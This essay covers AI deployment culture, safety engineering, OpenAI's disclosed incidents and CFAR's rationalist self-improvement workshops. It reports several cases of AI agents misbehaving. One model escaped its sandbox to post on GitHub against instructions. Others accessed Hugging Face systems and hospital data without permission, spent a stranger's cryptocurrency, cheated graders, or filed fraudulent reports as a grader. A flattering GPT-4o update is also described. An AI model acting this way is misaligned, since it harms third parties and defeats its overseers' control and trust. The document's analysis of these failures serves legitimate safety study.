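### Who is fit to decide?

In November 2026, AI leaders argued publicly about whether people should ever hand decisions to superintelligent AI. Axios reported that month in *Scoop: AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will* that some Anthropic employees think humanity will do so, and in many cases should. It also cited Amodei's past remarks about turning life-critical decisions over to AI. Altman and Alexandr Wang, Meta's AI chief, spoke in favor of keeping humans in charge, without naming Anthropic.

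According to Newsweek's *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (November 2026), Amodei called it "absurd" to suggest that he favoured surrendering human free will. He said AI should remain subject to democratic processes and distinguished an AI that governs society from one that completes a task, such as driving a car. Anthropic said it trains Claude not to undermine human oversight. Axios stood by its report.

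The view Axios attributed to the employees goes further than the old idea that engineers should make society's decisions. Engineers would build an AI and then hand those decisions over to it. Alexander hoped for something similar in "Meditations on Moloch", where only a superintelligence with human values could end destructive competition. The best argument for handing over decisions is accuracy. If an AI diagnosed cancer better than any doctor, people would die if we insisted on the doctor's judgement. But a perfect forecast of a rent cap's effects wouldn't settle how to weigh tenants' interests against landlords'.

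Amodei's distinction works well for cars, because a legislature sets the speed limit and can change it. It works less well for a housing office that lets an AI decide thousands of applications. Each decision is a task, but together they determine who gets a home. If the officials can no longer follow the AI's reasoning, they may have let it set housing policy without voting to do so.

Altman and Wang's position also has a gap, because "humans" could mean voters or a handful of executives. Five days after the Axios report, Altman and Brockman proposed their limits on how far AI may exceed human ability. Humans would stay in charge under that proposal, but the people who run the AI companies would be the ones to agree on the limits.

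## Release and fix, or prove it safe first?

Under Altman and Brockman's proposal, an AI company would have to show that its safeguards were adequate before it passed each limit. Aircraft makers and nuclear operators have worked roughly this way for decades. Software start-ups, by contrast, usually release an early version, watch what goes wrong and repair it, an approach Facebook summed up in its old motto, "move fast and break things". This approach suits photo apps but may not suit AI, which could kill people.

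Start-ups have good reasons to release first and fix later, since customers often can't say what they want until they have tried something. A photo app that crashes for one user in a hundred does little harm. The company receives crash reports and sends out a fix that evening.

Releasing a product and fixing it later works only when failures are visible, limited and reversible. The harm from the drug thalidomide met none of these conditions. Doctors prescribed it to pregnant women for about four years before anyone established that it caused severe birth defects. By then it had harmed thousands of children in dozens of countries, and withdrawing it could not reverse that harm.

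### Fifty releases

Suppose each new AI model has a 1 percent chance of causing a disaster that nobody can undo, and that these chances are independent. The chance of getting through one release safely is 0.99, so the chance of at least one disaster in 50 releases is:

1 − 0.99^50 ≈ 39.5%

To keep the total below 1 percent, the risk from each release would have to be about 1 in 5,000.

A defender of iteration can object that the risk should fall as developers learn. If each release taught them enough to halve the risk of the next, the total risk would stay just under 2 percent however many models they released. But each model is more capable than the last, which may push the risk up. Developers also can't learn from the disaster itself, so they have to learn from smaller failures that resemble it.

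### How safety engineers work

Safety engineers show that a system is acceptably safe before it operates. They begin with hazard analysis. Suppose a company wants to give an AI research agent access to the Internet. One hazard is that the agent copies private data from somebody else's computer. Engineers can draw a fault tree, which starts from that event and works back to the combinations of failures that could cause it. Here, the agent has to attempt the copy, the network block has to fail, and the monitoring system has to miss the attempt.

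If each of these happens independently one time in a hundred, the agent copies private data in one task in a million. But an agent clever enough to get past the block may usually get past the monitor too. If it always does, the rate is one in 10,000, which is a hundred times higher.

Somebody then has to decide what rate is tolerable. Other industries have published numbers:

| System | Event | Highest tolerable rate |
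|---|---|---|
| Airliner | Any one failure that would probably destroy the aircraft | About 1 in a billion per flight hour |
| American nuclear reactor | Damage to the core | About 1 in 10,000 per year |
| Industrial safety device, strictest grade | Failure when needed | 1 in 10,000 |
| Industrial safety device, loosest grade | Failure when needed | 1 in 10 |

The aviation figure comes from a simple calculation. Regulators found that airliners had about one serious accident per million flight hours, and that failures in the aircraft's own systems caused roughly a tenth of them. They wanted new designs to do no worse, which allowed one such accident per 10 million hours. They assumed that an aircraft has about 100 possible system failures that could cause a serious accident, so they allowed each one once per billion hours. The 100 was a guess, but anyone can see how the limit was calculated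 and dispute it.

In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Khlaaf and West (2025) trace this way of thinking to Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who had worked on the atomic bomb. Starr proposed that nuclear power should cause at most about 100 deaths a year per million people, roughly the risk people accept in everyday life. He also thought that in a democracy, engineers should estimate the risks and society should decide which to accept.

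The last step is the safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use in a particular setting. Britain began to require safety cases for offshore oil platforms after an explosion on one, Piper Alpha, killed 167 people in 1988. The burden of proof is on the operator, who has to persuade the regulator that the platform is safe.

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, objects that checking parts one at a time misses accidents in which every part works as designed. NASA's Mars Polar Lander crashed in 1999, probably because the jolt of its legs unfolding triggered the sensors meant to detect the ground. The software then shut off the engines about 40 metres up, as it was designed to do on landing.

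Leveson treats safety as a property of the whole system, including its operators, managers and regulators. For every safety instruction, such as an order to stop the AI agent, engineers ask what would happen if somebody gave it too late, gave it needlessly or never gave it. The order might come too late because the monitor sends alerts only after a task has finished, or because managers criticise staff who interrupt profitable work. Dobbe (2022), in *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, draws on Leveson's work to argue that technical changes to a model can't by themselves make an AI system safe.

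Safety engineering has a mixed record. The accidents at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima damaged five reactor cores in roughly 20,000 reactor-years of operation worldwide, or one per 4,000 reactor-years. That is more than twice the American benchmark, though Chernobyl's Soviet designers did not use that benchmark. In 2006, a fire destroyed a British Nimrod aircraft over Afghanistan and killed 14 people, even though the aircraft had a safety case. An official review found the safety case full of errors and blamed a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for decades.

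### OpenAI's argument for iterative deployment

OpenAI's version of release and fix is iterative deployment, which means releasing systems in steps and learning from what goes wrong in use. The company explained its reasons in *How we think about safety and alignment* (March 2025). It had once expected AGI to arrive in a sudden jump from systems that solve toy problems to one that changes the world. On that view, people could learn little from the earlier systems, so it made sense to treat each one with more caution than its abilities seemed to warrant. OpenAI gave this as its reason for initially withholding GPT-2, a text generator, in 2019.

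OpenAI now sees the first AGI as one point in a series of steadily more useful systems. On this view, developers learn from each system how to make the next one safe, and gradual releases give society time to adapt. The company concluded that "deployment aids rather than opposes safety".

Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former policy lead, accused the company of "rewriting history" (Nolan, 2025, *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history*). OpenAI had released GPT-2 in stages over nine months, which Brundage considered an early case of iterative deployment. He also feared that the statement would place the burden of proof on people who wanted to hold a model back. Who bears that burden is a larger difference between the two cultures than the timing of releases. An aircraft maker must show that a new design is safe before it can carry passengers, even if no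 critic has proved it dangerous.

OpenAI's best argument is that nobody can engineer against a failure that nobody has observed or imagined. Sheahan (2026), in *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, writes that "unknown unknowns" appear only when models are exposed to the full range of real use. Aviation has had the same problem. In 1954, two planes of the first jet airliner model, the Comet, broke up in flight because of metal fatigue. The manufacturer had tested a fuselage for fatigue, but it had already put the same fuselage under unusually high pressure, which strengthened the metal and made the result too optimistic. Investigators found the fault only after the crashes. Aviation became safe partly by learning from accidents, so iteration is not a distinctively Californian idea.

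OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a similar surprise. The company had given some of its staff access to a model built to work alone for long periods. In one test, they told the model to post its results only on Slack, the office messaging service, but the published instructions for the task said to post them on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. The model spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it, and posted on GitHub. Earlier models had given up, and OpenAI's existing tests had not revealed the new model's persistence.

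OpenAI paused access and turned the failures into new tests. It also trained the model to remember instructions during long tasks and added a monitor that tracks whole sequences of actions, since each step can look harmless alone. When staff replayed some of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad behaviour, and OpenAI judged the missed cases to be minor. Iteration worked well here because OpenAI saw the problem, only a few people had access, and the company could switch the model off.

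A release to the public is harder to limit. OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model in April 2025 after the model began to flatter users absurdly. *OpenAI's myopia just keeps causing alignment problems*, a post on a LessWrong mirror site, blames the company for training the model on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. So feedback from release had helped cause the problem it later exposed. The post also links GPT-4o to delusions and suicides, including some after the company withdrew the update. If that is right, restoring the earlier version reversed only part of the harm.

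### Yudkowsky's first critical attempt

In *AGI Ruin* (2022), Yudkowsky argued that alignment has to work on the "first critical try". He accepted that developers can experiment as often as they like on weak systems. But at some point, somebody will run a system that could kill everyone if its goals were wrong. If the alignment method fails on that system, nobody will be left to improve it.

Evidence from weaker systems may not help much. An AI that would lose a fight with its developers has a reason to obey them whatever its goals are, so its obedience reveals little about what it would do if it could win. Yudkowsky and Soares compare the problem to launching a space probe, which engineers can't bring back to the workshop. Engineers could test the Mars Polar Lander's parts on Earth, but they couldn't test the complete system until it landed on Mars.

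People who expect gradual progress can reply that there may be no single critical attempt. An AI slightly too weak to take over a country might try to take over a data centre and fail, which would warn everyone. This reply depends on dangerous systems failing noticeably before they succeed. If they don't, releasing steadily more capable systems is a terrible way to find out where the danger begins.

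OpenAI partly accepts the objection. In its 2025 statement, the company called lessons from earlier models "useful but not definitive" for later ones, and said it might keep some future models in secure settings or share only the tools they produce. But it expected to find ways to reduce unacceptable risks so that people could have the benefits. Yudkowsky thinks nobody currently knows how to do this for superintelligence.

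Safety engineering doesn't provide an easy answer to Yudkowsky either. Even aircraft makers can't establish a rate of one failure per billion hours by testing alone, because a billion hours is about 114,000 years. They combine the known failure rates of parts with evidence that the parts fail independently, and nobody has comparable figures for the inside of an AI model.

Looser limits are easier to test. To be 95 percent confident that a model fails in fewer than one task in 10,000, a developer needs about 30,000 tasks in a row without a failure. A company could run that many in a few days. But the result applies only if the model behaves the same way in tests as in real use, and a model that can detect a test may behave differently. Requiring developers to prove superintelligence safe first may therefore mean requiring them not to build it yet, which is what Yudkowsky wants.

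### The profession's words without its thresholds

Heidy Khlaaf, a safety engineer at the AI Now Institute, and Sarah Myers West accuse AI companies and safety organisations of "safety revisionism", which means using the terms of safety engineering while replacing its methods with vague substitutes. For example, they criticise Google DeepMind's safety framework for setting a target "based on a safety case", when a safety case is supposed to show that a system meets a target that society has already set.

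They also object to promises that a model won't "cause large-scale catastrophe" when the company hasn't defined a catastrophe or said what probability of one is tolerable. They point out that aviation regulators certify a particular design under particular requirements, not vehicles in general. Similarly, good results on general tests don't show that an AI model is fit to select military targets.

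Dobbe (2025), in *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms*, makes a similar complaint about the International AI Safety Report, which 96 experts wrote for governments. They conceded that in many cases the best methods offer "no quantitative risk estimation or guarantees" of the kind other safety-critical fields have. Dobbe also calls safe general-purpose AI an oxymoron. That seems too strong, because engineers already certify ordinary computers for particular jobs, such as controlling a car's brakes, without certifying computers in general. Regulators could approve uses of AI in the same way. But this wouldn't protect anyone from a model that causes trouble before it has an approved use, for instance during training.

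Khlaaf and West are right about the missing numbers, but they are too quick to dismiss the hazards that worry AI safety researchers. In 2025 they called claims about models acting autonomously speculative and impossible to verify. OpenAI has since published detailed cases of its agents getting around restrictions, and a hazard analysis that left out such behavior would now be negligent. Khlaaf and West also say that talk of existential risk serves to speed up the adoption of AI, but this charge, like O'Sullivan's similar one, doesn't fit people who campaign for a ban.

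The dispute partly depends on whether AI safety is a branch of safety engineering. Harding and Kirk-Giannini distinguish the modest claim that AI developers should learn from safety engineers from the stronger claim that work belongs to AI safety only if it uses their methods. They reject the stronger claim because it would exclude other work that aims to prevent harm, such as proposals to license large models and Bostrom's reasoning about goals. It would probably also exclude Yudkowsky's argument about the first critical attempt. Khlaaf and West need only the modest claim, because a company that says it has a safety case should have one regardless of what else counts as AI safety.

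### Company frameworks as engineering documents

The main safety documents AI companies publish are frameworks that describe which abilities would make a model dangerous and what the company would do about them. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company also uses to meet legal requirements, covers risks that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage in a single incident. Its older *Preparedness Framework* sets a much higher bar, defining "severe harm" as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

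The governance framework sorts models into three tiers for each of three risks: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; and loss of control. It has no tiers yet for a fourth risk, harmful manipulation. For loss of control, a tier 2 model roughly matches a human expert on long tasks and can reliably evade many kinds of detection. A tier 3 model outperforms the best experts on most complex projects, and monitoring can't reliably rule out that it is escaping human control. OpenAI describes these tiers as exploratory, except where they cover the risks of AI improving itself.

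Parts of this resemble good engineering. OpenAI treats a model as having crossed a threshold unless it can rule that out, and won't deploy one whose remaining risk exceeds "acceptable levels". It also writes down why it considers a risk acceptable and what could make that reasoning fail. But the framework's rules for accepting risk set no maximum probability for an accident that kills 50 people, so a reader can't tell whether the company would accept a risk of one in a million or one in a hundred. OpenAI relies on "holistic judgment" and makes the decision itself, with advice from an internal safety group and sometimes outside experts.

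An outside regulator isn't a complete remedy. The US Federal Aviation Administration let Boeing's own staff do much of the certification work on the 737 MAX. One of the planes crashed in 2018 and another in 2019, killing 346 people in total.

Some AI researchers have tried to write proper safety cases. In 2024, Joshua Clymer and colleagues described four arguments a developer could make: that a model is unable to cause a catastrophe, that outside controls would stop it, that it is trustworthy although it could do harm, or that credible AI advisers judge it safe. The first is the easiest to check, but it fails once the model is capable enough to cause a catastrophe. Khlaaf and West object to letting AI advisers decide which risks are acceptable. Relying on those advisers is also circular, much like Good's hope that a superintelligence would explain how to control it.

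Anthropic came closer to the engineering standard in 2025, when it published a report on whether its Claude Opus 4 model might sabotage people's work in ways that could lead to a catastrophe. The report used evidence to assess one type of risk from one model, and Anthropic sent it to an outside evaluator, METR, for review. Anthropic concluded that the risk was very low but not negligible, but "very low" is not a number that anyone can compare with a limit. A company can also rewrite its own rules, as Anthropic did when it dropped its implied promise to pause.

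### OpenAI's 19 disclosed incidents

By 16 October 2026, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its AI misbehaving, according to *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026). Most happened in May or June. Iteration depends on noticing failures, and OpenAI missed many of these for months. It didn't learn of three of the four June cases it added that week until August or September.

In another incident, outside researchers led by the Nightingale Collective reported on 4 September that OpenAI's agents had left about 17,000 posts on a long-dormant German wiki. OpenAI acknowledged the next day that it had not disclosed the incident, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*, reported that the company had stayed quiet for weeks.

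OpenAI said there was no clear standard for reporting such behaviour. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* pointed out that the company had signed a European code with reporting deadlines, including five days for a serious cybersecurity breach. Fried and Sabin (2026) reported in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* that OpenAI has since promised to publish straightforward cases within six business days and those needing a minor investigation within 12. Complex cases can take longer.

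The failures also spread well beyond OpenAI. In the worst one, models OpenAI was testing broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems and reached some private data. By 26 September, OpenAI had warned more than 100 organisations about its agents' activity, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings* (2026). Parekh (2026), in *AI*, cites an Axios report that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were investigating tens of thousands of episodes. The 19 cases are therefore a small selection, and nobody can calculate a failure rate from them.

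Some of the damage was hard to undo. One agent downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data from a government website without permission, and another spent cryptocurrency from a stranger's wallet. OpenAI quickly closed the GitHub post, but other people had already read about the model's new training method and used it to set a series of records. The spread of that method did no harm, but a method for making a weapon would have spread just as easily.

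Many of these incidents happened while OpenAI was training or testing models, before any public release. A rule that requires a safety case only before release would have missed them. OpenAI's governance framework has a similar gap, because it mostly covers models deployed externally and covers internal use only in some cases. Safety engineers would count an agent with a live Internet connection as a system in operation, whether or not it had customers.

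The incidents also weaken the reply that nobody can prepare for failures that haven't happened yet. Fried and Sabin report that many security experts thought basic controls could have prevented a lot of the incidents. Safety researchers had predicted for years that a capable system might break rules to reach its goal. OpenAI's Kai Chen blamed inadequate security and models that had improved faster than the company expected.

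In response, OpenAI has blocked models from the live Internet during training and testing and extended its monitoring. In July it wrote that it had seen no serious evasion of safeguards in the several weeks since it restored access to the long-running model. That is encouraging, but OpenAI may have missed some evasions, since it had not yet noticed some of the June incidents elsewhere in its systems. A falling rate of serious failures per million tasks would be better evidence, if monitoring were equally good throughout. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) recommends that developers keep information for investigators and explains how a model's written reasoning can help identify causes.

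In *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems*, Mowshowitz praised OpenAI for pausing access and describing the failures openly. But he thought the industry had come to expect misaligned models and responded only when misalignment interfered with a planned deployment. OpenAI has since gone further. Mowshowitz relays a report by the journalist Alex Heath that the company had paused training of its Astra model for two weeks and was keeping a larger training run on hold while it added new safeguards. Altman told Heath that it was "a good time to slow down". Requiring safeguards before a system runs is much closer to safety engineering than to start-up practice.

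Training can also reinforce cheating. OpenAI uses AI models to grade other models' work, and its grader marked some of the answers based on the hospital data as correct. Forlini quotes Yoshua Bengio, who explains that when a scoring program doesn't notice cheating, "it pays out anyway", which makes such cheating more likely next time. A company that trains this way can end up selecting for failures it can't detect.

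The most recent of the 19 incidents took place on 6 October, when one of the graders tried to submit fraudulent reports about its findings. OpenAI disclosed it within ten days, far faster than it had disclosed the June cases.

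## Self-improvement culture and rationalist practice

Some people in the Bay Area try to improve themselves much as programmers fix bugs in software. The Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), a non-profit organisation in Berkeley, runs retreats where participants list the "bugs" in their lives and practise ways of fixing them. Some participants went on to work in AI safety. Critics can fairly ask whether the field got its sense of mission from evidence about machines or from the human potential movement, California's tradition of therapy and self-development.

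### Esalen, encounter groups and est

The human potential movement held that most people use only a fraction of their capacities. The American psychologist William James had said much the same in 1907. The popular version that people use only 10 percent of their brains is false, because brain scans show activity almost everywhere over the course of a day. The general idea is more reasonable, since anyone who could learn to swim but never has, for example, has an unused capacity.

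Michael Murphy and Richard Price founded the Esalen Institute in 1962 beside hot springs at Big Sur, on the coast south of San Francisco. Guests paid for seminars, massage, meditation and experimental psychotherapy. Esalen became best known for encounter groups, in which about a dozen people, mostly strangers, spent hours or days telling one another bluntly what they felt. The format drew heavily on group training that psychologists had developed for community leaders in New England in the 1940s.

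Werner Erhard, a former car salesman, started est (short for Erhard Seminars Training) in San Francisco in 1971. Over two weekends, a trainer in a hotel ballroom berated about 200 people, limited their toilet breaks and taught them that they were responsible for everything that happened to them. Several hundred thousand people had taken the course by the time Erhard replaced it in 1984.

Encounter groups could do harm. In 1971, the psychiatrist Irvin Yalom and the psychologist Morton Lieberman reported on about 200 Stanford students who had joined such groups. The researchers judged that 16 of the students had suffered lasting psychological damage, and that groups with aggressive, charismatic leaders carried the highest risk.

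Barbrook and Cameron criticised the virtual class for seeking fulfilment alone, through "therapy, spiritualism, exercise or other narcissistic pursuits", whereas hippies had treated self-development as part of social liberation. They also thought work had become the main route to fulfilment for people who lacked the hippies' free time.

Self-improvement culture is still easy to find in Silicon Valley. Adina Glickstein (2025) describes a start-up that teaches meditative states said to bring enlightenment in as little as five days. Her article, published in the art magazine Spike, borrows its title from the 1995 essay "The Californian Ideology". She also tried a headband that sends small electrical pulses into the brain, for people too busy to meditate, and it felt like ants crawling on her face. Such a headband may ease someone's anxiety about losing their job without making the job more secure.

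The complaint fits Erhard less well. In 1977 he helped found the Hunger Project, which aimed to end world hunger within 20 years, at first largely by persuading people that this was possible. He combined self-development with an enormous social goal, as the rationalists later did.

### Four and a half days at CFAR

Anna Salamon, Julia Galef, Valentine Smith and Andrew Critch founded the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR) in 2012, according to EA Forum's *Center for Applied Rationality*. Its legal name was the Feynman Foundation until July 2012, according to Timelines. CFAR (2025) counts about 60 workshops between 2012 and early 2020, when it stopped running them and "declared narrative bankruptcy". Salamon puts the number of guests at about 1,900 in *What's going on at CFAR?* (2025).

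An early announcement, *New applied rationality workshops (April, May, and July)*, offered three days of classes, six hours a day, in groups of four to six, for $3,900. The workshops resumed in November 2025 at $2,000 to $5,000, depending on income. About 25 people arrive at a large house on a Wednesday evening, usually share bedrooms, and stay until Sunday night or Monday morning. The first two days are mostly classes, and the remaining time is for combining the techniques with one another and with ordinary life. Davis_Kingsley and pregreene announced another workshop in the Bay Area for the autumn of 2026.

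Participants consider what CFAR calls the Hamming question, named after a mathematician who used to ask colleagues at Bell Laboratories what the most important problems in their field were and why they weren't working on them. In a newer activity called Questing, one person works on anything they like for about ten minutes while a partner helps as directed, and then they swap roles.

*Participant Handbook* (Sabien, 2021), a reference book for people who have attended the Center for Applied Rationality's workshops, grades the evidence behind each class on a five-step scale from "preliminary/tentative" to "established and confirmed". Werner Erhard's trainers did not hand out a comparable document.

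### Goal factoring and Focusing

Goal factoring is a way of finding out whether a costly habit is necessary. *Goal Factoring* illustrates it with Smith, who was teaching, writing dissertations and commuting between two cities, and resented the hours he spent grading. The steps are:

1. Choose an action that takes a lot of time or has an unclear purpose. Smith chose grading.
2. Prepare to accept any answer, including that the action is already the best option.
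3. List the goals it serves. Smith wanted to give students feedback, measure his teaching, motivate the class and show that he was competent and cared. He then imagined a button that would achieve all this without grading. He hesitated to press it, which told him that his list was incomplete.
4. Think of other ways to reach each goal, however silly. Smith considered paying somebody else to grade, or assigning grades at random.
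5. Imagine carrying out the new plan, and look for unmet goals and likely failures.

Smith eventually had students correct their own tests in red pen after each problem, which saved him time and gave them faster feedback. CFAR says the technique doesn't come from any particular body of psychological research and grades it "anecdotally strong". The technique isn't especially Californian either, since a factory manager might go through the same steps.

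Focusing looks much more like something from Esalen, but Eugene Gendlin developed it at the University of Chicago. As Sabien tells it, Gendlin noticed that therapy patients who made progress tended to hesitate and correct themselves, while those who arrived with a finished story got little out of it. CFAR's version works roughly as follows:

1. Choose a problem. One method is to say aloud, "Everything in my life is perfect right now", and notice what objection comes to mind.
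2. Sit comfortably and look for a physical sensation that goes with the problem, such as a tight chest. Gendlin called this a "felt sense".
3. Try a phrase that might describe it, such as "we've been fighting a lot", and wait to see whether the sensation responds.
4. Keep revising until a phrase fits. The person with the tight chest might arrive at "I'm the only one who's trying to fix things". The sensation often eases at that point.

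Sabien warns that a phrase may express what someone feels without being true. The other partner, for example, may be trying just as hard. Sabien also tells beginners not to start with anything traumatic.

### Where the ideas came from

Most of the theory behind rationalist practice comes from outside California. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky began studying systematic errors of judgement in Jerusalem around 1969, though both later taught in the Bay Area. The handbook borrows Kahneman's distinction between fast, automatic thinking and slow, deliberate thinking, and recommends using both.

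Probability theory supplies the standard for changing one's mind. Suppose a colleague hasn't answered an email, and the sender wonders whether he is angry. Say that 5 percent of colleagues are angry with the sender at any time, that angry ones ignore 80 percent of emails, and that the rest ignore 20 percent. By Bayes's theorem, named after an eighteenth-century English clergyman, the probability that he is angry is:

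(0.05 × 0.8) ÷ (0.05 × 0.8 + 0.95 × 0.2) ≈ 17%

His silence more than triples the probability, but he is still probably just busy. Kahneman and Tversky found that people often neglect the starting figure, here the 5 percent.

Rationalists also like to say that the map is not the territory, meaning that a belief about the world is different from the world. They took this from Alfred Korzybski, a Polish-born engineer whose system of "general semantics", published in 1933, was meant to stop people from confusing words with things.

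The human potential movement's clearest legacy is the residential retreat, where strangers talk frankly about their lives and hope to leave changed. The revived course also has a faint trace of the region's politics. It draws metaphors from Friedrich Hayek, whom the Extropians admired, and compares the way an economy combines scattered knowledge to the way a mind works, though people can find that comparison useful without wanting freer markets.

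### CFAR's follow-up study

In *2015 Longitudinal Study*, Keys compared participants' survey answers from shortly before a workshop with their answers about a year later. Of the 196 people who took the first survey between February 2014 and April 2015, 135 took the second. Thirteen of the 24 measures showed statistically significant improvement, compared with about one expected by chance.

Keys reports each change as an effect size, d, measured in standard deviations. With a d of 0.3, an average participant would move from the 50th percentile of the original group to the 62nd.

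| Measure | Change (d) | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Planning and finishing projects | 0.45 | Yes |
| Emotions help more than they hinder | 0.41 | Yes |
| Satisfaction with work or study | 0.36 | Yes |
| Conscientiousness | 0.24 | Yes |
| Happiness | 0.19 | Yes |
| Reasoning puzzle | 0.19 | No |
| Income | 0.05 | No |
| Hours worked | −0.10 | No |

The puzzle is the closest thing in the table to a test of rationality. Jack is looking at Anne, and Anne is looking at George. Jack is married and George isn't. Is a married person looking at an unmarried person? The answer is yes, because if Anne is married, she is looking at George, and if she isn't, Jack is looking at her. Before the workshop, 34 percent got it right, and afterwards 43 percent did. Different people answered each time so that practice couldn't help, but this made the groups small, and the difference could easily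 be due to chance. Tests of three other biases were too weak to detect any bias even before the workshop.

Keys acknowledges four weaknesses, including that participants rated themselves and that the workshop may have taught them which answers sound good. He therefore puts less weight on two of the largest effects, those for emotions and for planning around obstacles. People who gained nothing may also have ignored the second survey. If nobody who ignored it had changed, the top figure in the table would fall from 0.45 to about 0.31.

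The study had no control group, so participants might have improved anyway. Keys replies that conscientiousness normally rises by only about 0.03 a year at their age, but people who pay thousands of dollars for a self-improvement course may not be typical of their age. Participants may also have signed up at a low point and then recovered. Keys asked five CFAR staff about this, and they guessed on average that people arrived at a slightly high point, but this is weak evidence because the staff run the course. A small randomised trial in 2012 did find gains in emotional stability and in people's confidence that they could solve problems.

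CFAR's participants were probably a little happier and better organised a year later, perhaps partly because of the workshop. The study contains almost no evidence that they had become better at working out what is true.

### Training minds to reduce AI risk

That gap matters because better thinking was supposed to help prevent a catastrophe. Keys describes CFAR's long-term aim as a community of competent, clear-thinking and altruistic people who can solve important problems. Salamon writes that most of CFAR's donations from 2012 to 2020 came from donors concerned about AI risk, who gave either because CFAR recruited for MIRI (Yudkowsky's institute) and other safety groups or because they expected it to help with AI risk in some other way.

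CFAR's workshops succeeded in recruiting people to work on AI risk. Salamon recalls that some participants moved to the Bay Area to join MIRI, or helped to found the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk. CFAR's 2017 impact report found that its special programmes for AI researchers raised participants' expected impact on the world about 3.3 times as much as its ordinary workshops did. People who moved to the Bay Area also tended to show larger gains. But CFAR could not easily tell which programme had caused which gain, and people who chose an AI programme were presumably more likely to take up AI work anyway. Some gains may also have come from introductions to employers rather than from better reasoning.

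### Leverage Research, Black Lotus and the Zizians

In October 2021, Zoe Curzi published an account of her time at Leverage Research, a Bay Area organisation that studied psychology and hoped to transform society. She described hours-long sessions in which colleagues tried to remove "demons" that they thought rival groups had put into their minds, and said she had symptoms of trauma after she left. Jessica Taylor, a former MIRI researcher, followed with an account that compared MIRI and CFAR with Leverage. She linked her psychotic breakdown in 2017 to the secrecy and the talk of imminent doom around her. Some of the many replies on LessWrong disputed the comparison.

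Brennan (2025), in *Why Are There So Many Rationalist Cults?*, tried to explain why such things kept happening. Brennan interviewed ten people connected with Leverage and other groups, including the following two:

- Black Lotus, a camp at the Burning Man festival, had a leader who taught that people always act from hidden selfish motives.
- The Zizians, a small group of vegan anarchist transhumanists, have links to six violent deaths. Read, in *The Zizians and the Rationalist death*, calls these "at least six murders", but two of the dead belonged to the group, so Brennan's wording is better.

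Leverage began with a theory of how beliefs and goals fit together. Members drew diagrams of their own minds and reported what they "really" believed, which could lead someone to leave a partner over a passing irritation. Some later came to believe that mental processes could pass from person to person through tiny facial expressions. They called these processes demons, at first as a metaphor. By the end, members could have to work around someone's belief in magic even when deciding whose turn it was to get groceries.

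In Brennan's account, Yudkowsky's early essays seemed to promise that people could learn to think so well that they would help decide humanity's future. This appealed most to people with serious problems, many of whom had little money and nowhere else to live. Brennan adds that rationalists admire "taking ideas seriously", which means acting on everything a belief implies, and that they distrust conventional experts. But some then looked for experts they considered better. As Taylor told Brennan, "They do outsource their thinking to others, but not to the typical authorities."

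Brennan's most useful comparison is of how the groups spent their days. The healthier ones learned to program, wrote papers or built a dome in the desert, and could tell whether they had succeeded. The others spent up to ten hours at a time discussing one another's motives, such as whether eating the last crisp showed an intention to betray the group. Even within Leverage, the team that started a cryptocurrency did better than the teams that analysed each other. Brennan notes that this obsession with psychology has been common in the Bay Area since Esalen.

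Concern about AI risk made this worse, because people who believed that their depression or poor concentration was keeping them from preventing human extinction would try almost anything to fix it. Barbrook and Cameron had worried about self-development without a social purpose, but rationalist self-development at its worst had a purpose so large that it seemed to justify any amount of effort or pain.

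Brennan is a rationalist whose interviewees included former partners, which made the interviews unusually frank but also created a risk of bias. Ten interviews can't establish how common these groups are, and one interviewee suspected that rationalists are no more dysfunctional than anyone else, just dysfunctional in more interesting ways. Brennan is also too confident about the Zizians. She admits that any account of their inner life is speculative because the group has no former members, yet she says they were violent "really actually because" of an obscure theory about always escalating when threatened.

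### How the community responded

Brennan recommends keeping work, housing and therapy separate, having friends outside the movement, and being honest with newcomers about their chances of getting a job in AI safety. Brennan also suggests "ethical injunctions", such as a rule against murder that holds even when someone has a very good argument for breaking it.

All of CFAR's instructors now work very part-time, so they no longer depend on it for income or a sense of purpose. CFAR also now advises people with a history of mania or psychosis to stay away, or at least to consult a psychiatrist first. Salamon writes that she used to be frightened about AI "all the time", and that she and her colleagues too often tried to do something "to" their guests. She thinks the November 2025 workshop avoided this.

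Duncan Sabien, who wrote the handbook, commented on *CFAR update, and New CFAR workshops* (2025) that he would strongly discourage his friends and family from attending the workshops. He had worked at CFAR for three years, until 2019, and had come to believe that some staff put their own agendas ahead of participants' interests. His impression was that this had caused no problem for more than 95 percent of participants. Another commenter objected that without details nobody could check the charge or answer it. The objection is fair, but a prospective participant might reasonably give some weight to a former insider's warning.

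### Which safety arguments depend on this culture?

After a man allegedly threw a petrol bomb at Sam Altman's gate in April 2026, Religion News Service's *Is a secular religion propelling the AI race?* (2026) discussed Torres's charge that both sides of the AI debate share a secular religion. Epstein, in *Silicon Valley’s Obsession With AI Looks a Lot Like Religion*, also finds deities, moral codes and threats of damnation in the tech world. The resemblance is real in places, such as the talk of demons at Leverage.

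But people with no involvement in encounter groups or rationality workshops have also reached the central arguments for caution. Wiener wrote about machines that act too fast for their owners to control two years before Esalen opened. Yoshua Bengio, who works in Montreal, turned to AI safety in 2023 after seeing what ChatGPT could do. The value of OpenAI's incident reports as evidence does not depend on the merits of practices such as Focusing.

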